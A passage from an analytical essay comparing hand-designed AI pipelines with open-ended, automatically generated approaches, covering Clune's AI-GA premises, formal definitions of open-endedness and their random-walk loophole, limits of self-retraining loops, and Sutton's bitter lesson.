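Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence might be hard to evolve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes them as saying that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". These effects do make the argument a weaker guide to how much computation is needed. The figure of 10⁴¹ covers only one successful run of evolution, and nobody knows how many failed runs on other planets should be added to it. The forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* raises this problem for Cotra's estimate.

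Byrnes would reject evolution as a model for building AI even without these doubts. He notes that the Wright brothers borrowed ideas from soaring birds but didn't run an automated search over many generations of flying machines. He prefers to compare the genome with code and a person's lifetime of learning with a training run, which puts the engineers who write the code in evolution's place. He accepts that automated search will tune parts of the code but doubts that it will do most of the design.

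Byrnes mainly argues that an outer loop would take too long to design a learning algorithm. If each candidate must build up an understanding of the world from nothing before anyone can score it, one trial might last weeks or months, perhaps more than a year. A few dozen scores contain enough information to adjust some settings but nowhere near enough to design an unfamiliar algorithm from scratch. Programmers faced with such slow trials would examine each failure, form a hypothesis and run smaller tests, which is ordinary engineering. Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search would run slowly. If it needed to store and look up data, for instance, it might have to imitate a computer's memory by multiplying matrices, which would be several orders of magnitude slower. One commenter thought the slowdown would be far less than tenfold for almost any algorithm of interest.

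GPT-3 complicates the argument because both sides can cite it. Byrnes takes it as evidence that a simple learning algorithm written by people can learn common sense. His critics replied that GPT-3 had itself become a learning algorithm, since it could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability nobody had programmed. Both are right, but GPT-3 supports Clune's case less than it first appears to, because the search over weights that produced this way of learning took place inside a hand-designed pipeline, without any search over architectures or environments.

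The argument about slow trials also has a gap, because it assumes that an automated outer loop tests full-sized candidates and learns only from their scores. But the K2 Team compared data mixtures by using small models to predict the results of larger ones, and a language model running the loop could read the code and records of a failed run, as a programmer would. Byrnes's case is strong against a blind search that starts from nothing, but much weaker if the search begins with what human researchers already know.

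### Assembling the parts

Clune feared that people would have to discover dozens of building blocks and then fit them together. A single scaled architecture has since made much of his list unnecessary. Below is a rough sorting of some entries by what happens to them in a typical language-model pipeline.

| What happened to the block | Examples from Clune's list |
|---|---|
| Engineers still choose it | Attention, skip connections, normalization, activation functions, starting weights, optimizers, learning-rate schedules, regularization, advantage functions |
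| Training supplies some version of the ability | Planning, causal reasoning, theory of mind, models of the world, communication |
| Pipelines mostly do without it | Capsules, spatial transformers, Hebbian learning, eligibility traces |
| Researchers still lack a good general version | Remedies for catastrophic forgetting, efficient continual learning |

Engineers design about ten building blocks themselves, no more than in the ambitious combinations Clune mentioned in 2019. Most of these blocks fit into one repeated layer or one training rule, so the number of possible combinations matters much less than he feared. Language-model developers didn't have to build modules for planning or theory of mind, because they trained their models on text in which people plan, explain causes and discuss one another's beliefs. They needed no outer search to do this.

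Some of the difficulty Clune expected in combining modules has moved to combining datasets and training stages. The K2 Team's choices of data, training stages and model size interact, as the reversal in its trials of data mixtures suggests. But this difficulty has not stopped developers. Companies have built the large, dedicated teams that Clune thought scientific culture would discourage, and a university group managed the whole process for K2-Horizon.

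Like Clune, Byrnes expects general AI to need several quite different subsystems, much as the brain has a cortex, basal ganglia and cerebellum that do different jobs. But he doesn't think a long list of parts is a reason to leave the design to an outer loop, because programmers can already build systems with many parts. His example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which combined imitation of human players, several RL techniques and specialized network components. People wrote the algorithms for all of them.

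Clune's premise remains strongest in the last row of the table. If learning continually without forgetting needs an intricate mechanism, a person or an algorithm will still have to find it. The meta-learned system ANML is one candidate, but its small-scale success doesn't show that the method would work in a frontier model.

### Turning computation into ability

Clune expected AI-GAs to reach general AI first, partly because they could use as much computation as became available. A population of agents can always grow, and the generator can always make another environment. He contrasted this with the manual path, where progress depends on people finding and combining the pieces.

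Pretraining turned out to have the same advantage, since engineers can enlarge the network and the dataset without changing the basic recipe. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, finds that the scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's performance to its size, data and training computation, have mostly held since 2020. It also finds that Cotra was right to assume that progress would come mainly from more computation.

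Her largest error was underestimating how quickly researchers would improve algorithms. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was nearer 200%, so a given amount of computation did three times as much work as the year before. Multiplied by the 3.6-fold annual growth in computation, this makes effective computation grow almost elevenfold a year. The hand-designed route has therefore advanced through both more hardware and better human designs. Clune's premise describes the hardware growth well but allows for much less improvement in human designs.

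An algorithm can also consume more computation without making good use of it. Scaling laws let a developer estimate from small runs what a larger one will achieve before paying for it. POET offered no such estimates, and once it had exhausted its original terrain, further computation produced almost nothing until the researchers designed a richer one. Open-ended search benefits from more computation only while its space of environments still contains something worth finding.

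Pretraining is limited by the supply of human-made text, a limit that a successful environment generator would not share. Developers already stretch that supply with synthetic text, and reinforcement learning adds experience that no person wrote. If useful human data became the bottleneck, a process that made its own tasks would have an advantage. But developers of hand-designed pipelines can add such a process as one more stage and still design the architecture and learning rule themselves. Growth in computation alone therefore favors neither route.

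### Objectives that mislead

Clune's remaining and most distinctive premise is that very ambitious objectives are deceptive, so the search needs stepping stones. He argues that rewarding engineers for devices that heated food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Likewise, he says, a program to reduce carbon emissions that began a few centuries ago would not have led to nuclear power, which originated in abstract questions about light.

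Around 2010, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley built an algorithm on this idea called novelty search, which ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behavior differs from that of earlier candidates. Suppose a robot has to leave a maze in which one corridor ends just short of the exit. A search that rewards closeness to the exit gets stuck in that dead end. In novelty search, reaching the dead end soon stops being new, so the algorithm starts to favor robots that go elsewhere, including those that first move away from the exit. But a large world offers endless behaviors that are new and useless, so how well the method works depends heavily on which differences in behavior it counts.

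A fixed objective may cause problems even when it is reached. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that a network can reach its objective perfectly and still be badly organized inside. The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small neural network generated each picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its color. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then altered the parents' networks, occasionally adding neurons and connections, to make the next batch. Nobody set an overall target, and visitors found thousands of interesting images, including a skull.

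Kumar and colleagues then used ordinary gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical. Each neuron has some level of activity at every pixel, so the researchers could draw its activity as a picture and compare the networks neuron by neuron. Left-right symmetry appears in the evolved network's early layers and persists, but it doesn't appear in the trained copy until the output layer. Particular neurons in the evolved network also correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight in that network can open the mouth or make an eye wink, while similar changes to the copy just distort the face.

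They call the copy's organization a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means features that should be independent interfere with one another. They attribute the difference largely to the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry between about the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything like a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent was optimizing for the finished picture from the start. Earlier work by Brian Woolley and Stanley suggests that the objective matters more than the choice between evolution and gradients. When they gave Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm particular images as targets, it produced bloated networks too.

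A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder is a better way to train. Their evidence about large models is mixed. GPT-3 could add pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned addition separately for different kinds of object. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. More training might have unified the model's arithmetic, or it might only have covered more cases, and behavior alone doesn't show which. In 2025 an OpenAI image generator could add a thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

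If such fractures persist, Kumar and colleagues expect the worst effects at the edges of human knowledge, where training examples are scarce. Language models have since produced new results in research mathematics, which counts against the strong form of that prediction. It is still an open question whether a weaker form holds, in which better-organized models would need less data or computation to perform equally well.

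The case is stronger for forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared networks that computed y = |x|. They built one by hand from the identity

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

which captures the symmetry exactly, and trained others by gradient descent to fit the same curve. They then fine-tuned each network on positive values of x only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and raising it again, 20 times over. Finally, they checked the negative values, which the network had not seen during fine-tuning. The hand-built network had deteriorated slightly, while the others had forgotten much more. Picbreeder's networks showed the same advantage when Lehman and Stanley fine-tuned them on only part of a picture.

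The advantage disappeared when the new material clashed with the network's organization. Fine-tuning on a saw-tooth curve destroyed the hand-built network's symmetry. Changing the slope in one large jump also damaged it, but less. Lehman and Stanley also have no general method for producing well-organized networks, so they had to build theirs by hand or take them from Picbreeder, where human visitors had selected them.

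Two studies suggest different ways around that problem. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process images and text, in place of the human visitors. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but its parts did not correspond neatly to features such as eyes and mouths. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) keeps gradient descent and adds a learned term to the loss that rewards regular internal patterns. The test was modular division, a kind of arithmetic on which a network often memorizes the training examples long before it suddenly starts solving new problems correctly. With the extra term and a standard form of regularization, a transformer reached that point in less than a tenth of the usual steps. If this also works for large models, developers could repair the defect inside a hand-designed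 pipeline, without open-ended search.

The most important evidence against the premise is next-token prediction, a fixed objective that has produced far more general abilities than any open-ended search so far. Clune's argument gave little reason to expect this. One reason for its success is that the signal is never sparse, since even an untrained network gets a useful correction from every token. Another is that the training text contains the stepping stones of human culture along with the results, such as radar along with the microwave oven it led to. People found those steps through centuries of exploration without a common goal, and a model that learns to predict their writing doesn't have to find them again.

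This explanation does not undermine the premise for goals beyond the human record. The premise also applies to reinforcement learning, where the signal can be as sparse as in Clune's examples. The K2 Team's algorithm learns nothing from a task when every attempt at it fails. The usual remedy is to supply easier tasks first, but people may not know which easier tasks lead toward the solution to a problem that nobody has solved.

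## What open-endedness means and whether superhuman AI needs it

When nobody knows which tasks lead toward solving a problem, a system that solves it has to find those tasks itself. Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be able to keep making discoveries of this kind, and they wanted a definition of open-endedness precise enough to support proofs and measurements. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) had called a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that an observer considers new. Under that definition, television static is open-ended for an observer who sees every frame as different. Hughes and colleagues kept the observer but judged novelty by the errors in the observer's predictions instead of the observer's opinion.

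### The definition

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X(1), X(2), X(3) and so on, such as scientific papers, aircraft designs or successive versions of an agent during training. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict a later one, X(T). A loss ℓ(t,T) measures how wrong the prediction is. The observer has to choose this loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise they could ignore the system's artifacts and score themselves on a sequence of their own.

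The system displays novelty if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]

where E is the average over the system's randomness. So if the observer stops learning at time t, there is always an artifact further ahead that is harder to predict than any given one. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)]

which means that seeing more of the sequence always makes a given future artifact easier to predict. A system that meets both conditions is open-ended for that observer.

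Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student following another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers makes the later ones easier to predict. The loss expresses what the student finds interesting, so it would probably depend on a paper's method and not its font.

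Because nobody can observe a system forever, the definition includes a time horizon τ. A system is finitely open-ended if both conditions hold for all times before τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold no matter how large τ is. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts the definition as well suited to machine learning but acknowledges that it makes novelty subjective. Hughes and colleagues reply that the question has an objective answer once the observer is fixed.

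### Five test cases

Television static fails the novelty condition because later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If each pixel's brightness is a random number between 0 and 1, the best guess is always 0.5, and its average squared error is 1/12 for both the next frame and a frame a year ahead. A television that keeps switching to a new channel chosen at random fails the learnability condition. Each switch may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

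AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, passes the test for open-endedness when the observer is an expert player. The artifacts are the successive versions of its strategy. They win with moves that professionals would rarely play, and people who study them get better at playing against the program, yet later versions still beat them. An oracle who already knew the perfect strategy would find none of this new. An average player would eventually stop learning because the style had become too strange to imitate. A system can also pass the test without having explored everything. Researchers later found strategies simple enough for amateurs to use that beat programs modeled on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero.

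Hughes and colleagues consider AdA, a DeepMind agent that trains on a space of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world, to be open-ended for about a month. During that time, someone who follows its training keeps seeing new skills that build on earlier ones in an order that makes sense. The novelty then starts to level off because the tasks are not varied enough and the agent's network is not large enough. Hughes and colleagues think that ten times as much computation would almost certainly take AdA past the point where it stops being open-ended, and they expect POET to level off for a similar reason.

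Hughes and colleagues argue that a foundation model trained on fixed data is not open-ended for any observer who can model those data. Since the foundation model learned the data's distribution, another learner could too, and the model's output would then not keep surprising that learner. No person can model trillions of words, so this clear negative result applies to a hypothetical observer with a far better memory than ours. Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers, and they concede that such a model may seem open-ended to people because human memory is limited. They expect the model's limits to show in narrower areas such as planning.

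They also mention two ways around it. Developers periodically retrain their models on new data, so the data are not really fixed. A model's output also depends on its context, so an outside check on validity could in principle guide the model through endless recombinations of the knowledge it contains.

### A random walk passes too

The definition also lets in a process that nobody would call creative. Take a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step with mean 0 and variance 1. The best forecast of any later position is the last one observed. Its error is the sum of the steps in between, and the variances of independent steps add up, so

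E[(X(T) − X(t))²] = T − t

The table gives the expected error for a few cases.

| Forecast made at | T = 20 | T = 30 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| t = 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The error rises along each row, which is novelty, and falls down each column, which is learnability. Both patterns hold for every t and T, so a plain random walk is infinitely open-ended, whereas AdA was open-ended for a month. Yet the observer learns only the walk's current position and never gets better at predicting the next step, where the expected error stays at 1.

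None of the paper's appendices discusses a random walk, although several passages come close. Hughes and colleagues say that taking the expectation removes aleatoric uncertainty, the part of an error that comes from pure chance. Averaging removes the luck of individual draws but not the underlying uncertainty, which is constant for static and grows with the distance to T for a random walk. In an appendix, they suggest subtracting an estimate of the chance part from the loss. This would exclude the random walk, because nothing remains after the subtraction and neither condition can hold. However, the subtraction is a practical aid for estimating novelty from data, not part of the definition.

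A small change to the walk gets past the subtraction anyway. Suppose the walk also drifts by the same unknown amount at every step. After t steps, the observer's estimate of the drift has a variance of 1/t, and the expected squared error becomes

(T − t) + (T − t)²/t

Subtracting the part due to chance, T − t, leaves (T − t)²/t, which still rises with T and falls with t. At t = 10, it is 10 for T = 20 and 40 for T = 30. By t = 15, it has fallen to about 1.7 for T = 20. So a process with a single unknown number would still count as open-ended.

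Another appendix restates the definition in terms of compression. Later artifacts must need longer descriptions, but the description of any given artifact must get shorter when more of the history is available. A random walk also satisfies this version, since its possible positions spread out over time and take more bits to record.

One variant of learnability does exclude the random walk. It requires the chance that the later forecast does no better than the earlier one to stay below some small δ, rather than comparing average losses. If the steps follow a normal distribution, a forecast of position 20 made at time 15 does worse than one made at time 10 about 35% of the time. For forecasts made one step apart, the figure approaches 50% as the target gets further away, so the walk fails for any fixed δ below one half. This makes the variant stricter for a random walk than the comparison of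 average losses, although Hughes and colleagues call it the weaker notion. It would probably exclude a good deal of real research too, because reading one more paper seldom makes a distant forecast reliably better.

Changing the loss doesn't help much. With normally distributed steps, any loss that grows with the distance between forecast and outcome gives the same result, as does one that only records whether the forecast missed by more than 1. An observer who finds the walker's position uninteresting could choose a loss that ignores it. But share prices move roughly like random walks, and traders have good reason to care about them, so the stock market would be open-ended for a trader. Leaving the loss to the observer answers the objection only by letting the observer decide what is worth learning, and Sigaud and colleagues had already left a similar decision to the observer.

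### Stricter definitions

An agent can keep producing novel and learnable behavior without getting better at anything, as Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, point out. They tie open-endedness to reward instead. Their setting is the bandit, a simple environment in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward that depends on some unknown facts, θ. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ as the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to pick actions worth ρ on average:

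B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A with an expected reward of at least ρ

Here I(θ; A) is mutual information, which measures how much the choice of action A reveals about θ. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to time.

Most familiar bandit problems are not open-ended. Naming the best of 1,000 slot machines takes at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so there is soon nothing useful left to learn. This holds even if one pull reveals a machine's payoff to infinitely many decimal places, because the extra digits don't lead to a better choice. Having infinitely many machines with independent payoffs doesn't make a bandit open-ended either, because the bit-equivalent grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

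Zhu and Van Roy had to construct an example that passes, which they call the insatiable linear bandit. It works like an endless row of switches, each of which adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward when on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so about five switches in six lower the reward. The agent has to find the useful ones by trial, and there are always more to find. Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm, fails because it would turn on infinitely many switches at once, but a modified version succeeds.

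A random walk doesn't meet this definition because it offers no actions and no reward. But the definition requires a reward fixed in advance, which Clune and Stanley distrust in ambitious searches. It also describes what an environment makes possible, whereas Hughes and colleagues describe what a system produces. An agent that flips switches forever earns more and more reward without ever finding a new kind of thing.

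*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) defines open-endedness by how a system builds its solutions. The framework starts from a minimal set of primitives, such as comparing two items or retrieving a similar one, and a set of rules for combining them. The closure is everything that these rules can build from the primitives, and open-endedness is the capacity to search it for solutions across very different worlds. In Momennejad and Raileanu's view, systems such as POET reuse whole skills but rarely break them down into parts that would transfer elsewhere. An unlimited closure is easy to get, since the steps +1 and −1 already generate every whole number, so the more demanding part of the definition is that the results must solve problems in many worlds. They also mention epiplexity, a recent measure of how much structure an observer with limited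 computation can extract from data, as distinct from unpredictable noise. A random walk should score poorly on it, since a very short rule describes everything about the walk except the noise.

### The necessity argument

The case that Hughes and colleagues make can be set out in four steps:

1. A superhuman AI outperforms every person at a wide range of tasks, and discovery is among them.
2. Continued discovery yields artifacts that are novel and learnable, so a superhuman AI is open-ended.
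3. Training on a fixed body of data is unlikely to produce such a system.
4. Developers therefore need open-ended methods to reach superhuman AI.

Superhuman ability does not obviously require endless discovery. A system could outperform every lawyer, programmer and radiologist even if it stopped improving on the day of its release. The argument that open-endedness is necessary is stronger if the tasks include long research projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, sets the threshold for superintelligence at outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. A system that met this threshold would have to discover a great deal, but only over a long, finite period, and the formal definition of open-endedness requires novelty that never ends.

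There is more trouble with learnability. A superhuman AI might make discoveries that no person could follow, just as an average Go player stops learning from AlphaZero. It would then no longer be open-ended for human observers, even if it kept making discoveries. Hughes and colleagues accept this and suggest that such an AI might still count as open-ended by its own judgment, but that changes the claim. Being open-ended for people doesn't follow from superhuman ability alone. It is a property that a useful and safe system ought to have, and Hughes and colleagues treat it as one when they argue, in discussing safety, that designers should build systems that help human observers keep up.

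The random walk creates another problem, because a few lines of code that add up random numbers are open-ended under the formal definition. If so little is enough, the claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended is easy to accept but gives developers almost no guidance on how to build it. The argument depends on a richer idea of discovery, closer to the scientific work that Hughes and colleagues give as their example.

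### From the finished system to its training

Even if every superhuman AI must be open-ended, that describes the finished system rather than how it was trained. A short program can list all the provable statements of arithmetic in order of proof length, and it never runs out of new ones, although nobody trained it. The program is far too slow at finding anything interesting to be a model for building AI, but it shows that a system can keep producing new results without endless training.

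Voyager, an agent for the game Minecraft, is a more practical example. A language model proposes tasks, writes small programs to carry them out and stores the ones that work in a library. The agent keeps acquiring skills while the language model's weights stay the same, and Hughes and colleagues cite it as an early case of such improvement. They would reasonably count its loop as an open-ended method, but developers can add such a loop to a model after training it in the ordinary way.

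The paper's claim about training data is weaker than its title suggests. Hughes and colleagues point out that a sufficient dataset must be possible, since any superhuman AI will have been trained on some total amount of data, but they doubt that anyone could collect such a dataset efficiently beforehand. In their view, producing things that are new and learnable requires constantly adjusting to what one has already produced and to what the observer now knows, and people seldom record how they do this. Published science, for instance, contains many more results than false starts.

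This claim about efficiency is plausible, and developers have already acted on part of it, for instance by training K2-Horizon on records of AI agents at work and on its own attempts at tasks. Hughes and colleagues list four paths to open-endedness: reinforcement learning, self-improvement, task generation and evolutionary algorithms. All four could fit into a hand-designed pipeline. Their argument therefore supports learning from experience but gives no particular reason to automate the search for architectures or learning rules, which Clune's proposal also requires.

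### The forecast of a plateau

In 2024 Hughes and colleagues also predicted that the gains from scaling alone, using passive data, would soon plateau. They gave no date or measure, so the forecast is hard to judge.

Progress as a whole clearly didn't stop. Genewein and colleagues list results that include AI-generated proofs of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and of a finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But frontier models are now trained on much more than passive data. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, which often consist of synthetic reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computation as pretraining, or more. They also report a fairly broad consensus that the basic recipe of pretraining and fine-tuning is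 not enough for human-level AI, and they say outright that scaling up pretraining alone will not be enough either.

So the forecast was right about where developers would put their effort, but it is less clear whether it was right about a plateau. Developers may have turned to reinforcement learning because pretraining had stopped producing gains, or because reinforcement learning had begun to produce larger gains for the same resources even though pretraining was still improving models. The scaling laws mostly held, which favors the second explanation. Today's frontier models can't settle the question, because none of them shows how capable it would have become with passive data alone.

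Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will run out later this decade. They note that a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can degenerate. Developers can avoid this by using extra computation to improve a model's answers and then training the next model on them, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its own search. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the shortage may slow progress without stopping it, and they consider many of the likely remedies extensions of the present approach.

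### Retraining and a model's initial range

A mathematical result reported in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) seems to support the view that such loops have a limit. According to the paper, if retraining preserves a system's range, the system cannot discover anything outside the range it started with. Cao and Yang add that strong discovery requires human help, among other things.

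The original claim is more modest. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) study a loop in which a model generates candidates, a verifier accepts some, and developers retrain the model on those. The model's support is the set of candidates it has any chance of producing. If retraining never adds to this set, every discovery lies within the initial set, however long the loop runs. The proof is a short induction because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion.

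Language models fit the assumption, but the result tells us almost nothing about them because they give every possible text at least a tiny probability. Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge this and say the relevant range is a model's effective support, meaning whatever it can produce with non-negligible probability on the available computing budget. But retraining can enlarge the effective support without changing the literal one. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will find the whole solution once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 50%, the model will find the solution about once in a thousand attempts. Researchers still dispute how far reinforcement learning enlarges the effective support of real models, and the theorem can't settle that question.

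Avestimehr and colleagues also don't show that human help is necessary. They list it as one way to expand the support, alongside mutation, composition and broader exploration.

Their results on candidates already within range are more informative. If each round of retraining favors what the verifier has accepted before, the advantage compounds. An undiscovered solution whose relative probability halves each round will be about a million times less likely after 20 rounds, and the model may never find it even though it could have at the start. Pulling each update partway back toward a fixed base, such as the pretrained model, prevents this by keeping every candidate's probability within a constant factor of its probability under the base. This keeps the solutions the base can already reach within the model's range, but does not add new ones.

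Verification also gets harder as the loop succeeds. Let M be the probability that the model generates a valid result it hasn't found before, and U the probability that it generates an invalid one. Let r and δ be the rates at which the verifier accepts each kind. When new discoveries are rare, the share of errors among newly accepted results is roughly

δU / (rM + δU)

Suppose the verifier accepts every valid result and only one invalid result in a thousand, and 90% of the model's output is invalid. If one candidate in a hundred is a new discovery, about 8% of the new results it accepts are mistakes. If discoveries become a hundred times rarer, that share rises to 90%, even though the verifier is just as accurate. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Formal mathematics largely avoids it because a proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but a loop that relied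 on a language model's opinion of scientific hypotheses would be very vulnerable to it.

### The vocabulary and verifier gaps

Cao and Yang want more than a reliable verifier. They accept that current systems search very well, but say that people supply both the concepts used in the search and the test of its success. Their term "vocabulary gap" refers to the difficulty of inventing new concepts and keeping them for later use. The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping when its benefits may appear only later. They therefore look at what happens inside an open-ended system, whereas Hughes and colleagues look at its output. They also think that Momennejad and Raileanu's compositional approach doesn't go far enough, because it combines primitives that somebody must already have supplied.

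Cao and Yang propose two conditions for a useful new concept π, given a family of tasks f. The concept must save more than it costs:

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f)

where L(π) is the length of the concept's own description, L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to f that a search can find on a fixed budget, and L′(f) is the same length once the concept is available. For example, a 50-line function that shortens a program from 100 lines to 60 isn't worth writing for one program, but it saves 350 lines over ten of them. The concept must also bring at least one task within reach that the search could not solve before.

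As written, these conditions interfere with each other. Cao and Yang give an unsolvable task an infinite length, so if the family contains one, the right-hand side of the inequality is infinite. Any concept that makes all the tasks solvable then passes, however large the left-hand side is. If one task remains unsolvable, both sides are infinite and every concept fails. Comparing lengths makes sense only for tasks that were already solvable, which is presumably what they intended.

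Their main evidence for the vocabulary gap is a thought experiment about whether a model that has never encountered mathematics, when shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, would invent the concept of number and go on using it. They say that no current system does this, but they don't report a test. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar case, in which developers train a modern model on an equally large amount of text that contains only pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. No person of that time could have done so either, and the people who eventually did had two more centuries of experiments and mathematics to draw on. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a fairer version, which gives an AI only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. He said in 2025 that AI would fail. Einstein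 is the only person known to have passed this test, so it suits a claim about superhuman AI better than one about general AI.

Machines can already extend their vocabulary in limited settings, as Cao and Yang point out. DreamCoder, a program-writing system, solves a set of tasks, turns recurring pieces of its solutions into named functions, and uses the enlarged library on later tasks. People still choose the programming language, the tasks and the test of success. A language model can also define a term and then reason with it. Cao and Yang object that the term is lost when the context ends, but an agent can save it to a file, and developers can train the next model on it. This part of the gap looks like an engineering problem that a hand-designed pipeline could handle.

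Part of the verifier gap is only delay. A drug trial may take years, but people know in advance what would count as success. The gap is harder to close when the standard of success depends on the new concept. The concept of entropy, for example, proved its worth through theories and technologies that nobody could have described without it, so no test from before its invention could have measured its full value. In mathematics, a proof checker accepts new definitions, so an AI system can enlarge its vocabulary while the verifier stays the same. The checker confirms that each proof is valid, but it can't confirm that a definition will be useful to later mathematicians.

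Letting a system revise its own standards also has risks. Eurisko, a discovery program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, could change the rules by which it judged its own ideas, and some rules survived by getting credit for other rules' successes. Cao and Yang suggest using stand-in measures, such as how much a concept shortens existing explanations, and correcting them whenever real results arrive. They also suggest keeping some apparently useless ideas for longer, as happens in human science when many researchers follow their curiosity in different directions.

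Cao and Yang conclude that larger models, more data and longer searches will not necessarily bring AI closer to open-endedness. They support this with a ladder of autonomy and place no system at its top level, which requires revising both concepts and standards. But they define the levels by the same two abilities they say AI lacks, so the ladder restates their diagnosis and isn't separate evidence for it. The diagnosis also gives no reason to prefer AI-GAs, because Cao and Yang apply it to POET and Clune's framework too, where designers still largely specify what counts as novel, solvable or interesting. Clune suggests rewarding environments in which experienced agents learn faster than beginners, but this is also a fixed standard, and an algorithm that followed it could not recognize a valuable environment that failed to meet it.

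## The bitter lesson and the rival claims made on it

Designers who specify in advance what counts as interesting in a search build some of their own knowledge into it. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers have been building in their own knowledge for seventy years and that this has held them back in the long run. People who otherwise disagree about how to reach general AI cite the essay in support of their own views.

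Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to treat the computation they have as fixed. The obvious way to improve a system is then to build in what they know about the problem. Soon afterward, far more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it overtakes the specialized one. The table below lists Sutton's four examples. Its last column adds what people still contributed to the winning systems, which he mentions only in passing or not at all.

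| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Massive search, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Thousands of features for judging positions |
| Go | Human understanding, to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play | The rules of the game |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then deep learning | Huge training sets |
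| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes, SIFT features | Deep neural networks | Convolution and a few other assumptions about images |

Chess supports Sutton's argument less well than he suggests. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, examined about 200 million positions per second, but the physicist Michael Nielsen points out in a reply to the essay that it also relied on a lot of chess knowledge. It judged positions by roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert analysis. One gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's developers considered this critical to the second game of the match. AlphaZero, which started with only the rules, is a much better example of search and learning winning without such help. It came two decades later, and Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue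 in 1997. Sutton says that general methods win "ultimately", but researchers can't tell from that what to do this decade.

Sutton sees the same four steps in each field. First, researchers build knowledge into their systems. This helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder it by complicating the system and taking time that could have gone into general methods. Finally, a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

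Sutton recommends building in only "meta-methods", meaning methods that can find and capture the world's complexity. He would leave out people's ideas about space, objects, symmetries and other agents. He wants agents that can discover things as people do, not ones that contain what people have discovered.

The bitter lesson does not imply that any particular recipe is enough for general AI. A method can use unlimited computation and still improve too slowly to matter, or improve at the wrong thing. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes how readers of Sutton's essay came to believe that "Scale Is All You Need", and argues that scale is necessary but insufficient. Sutton himself says that AI needs sophisticated algorithms that scale with computation.

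### The scaling hypothesis

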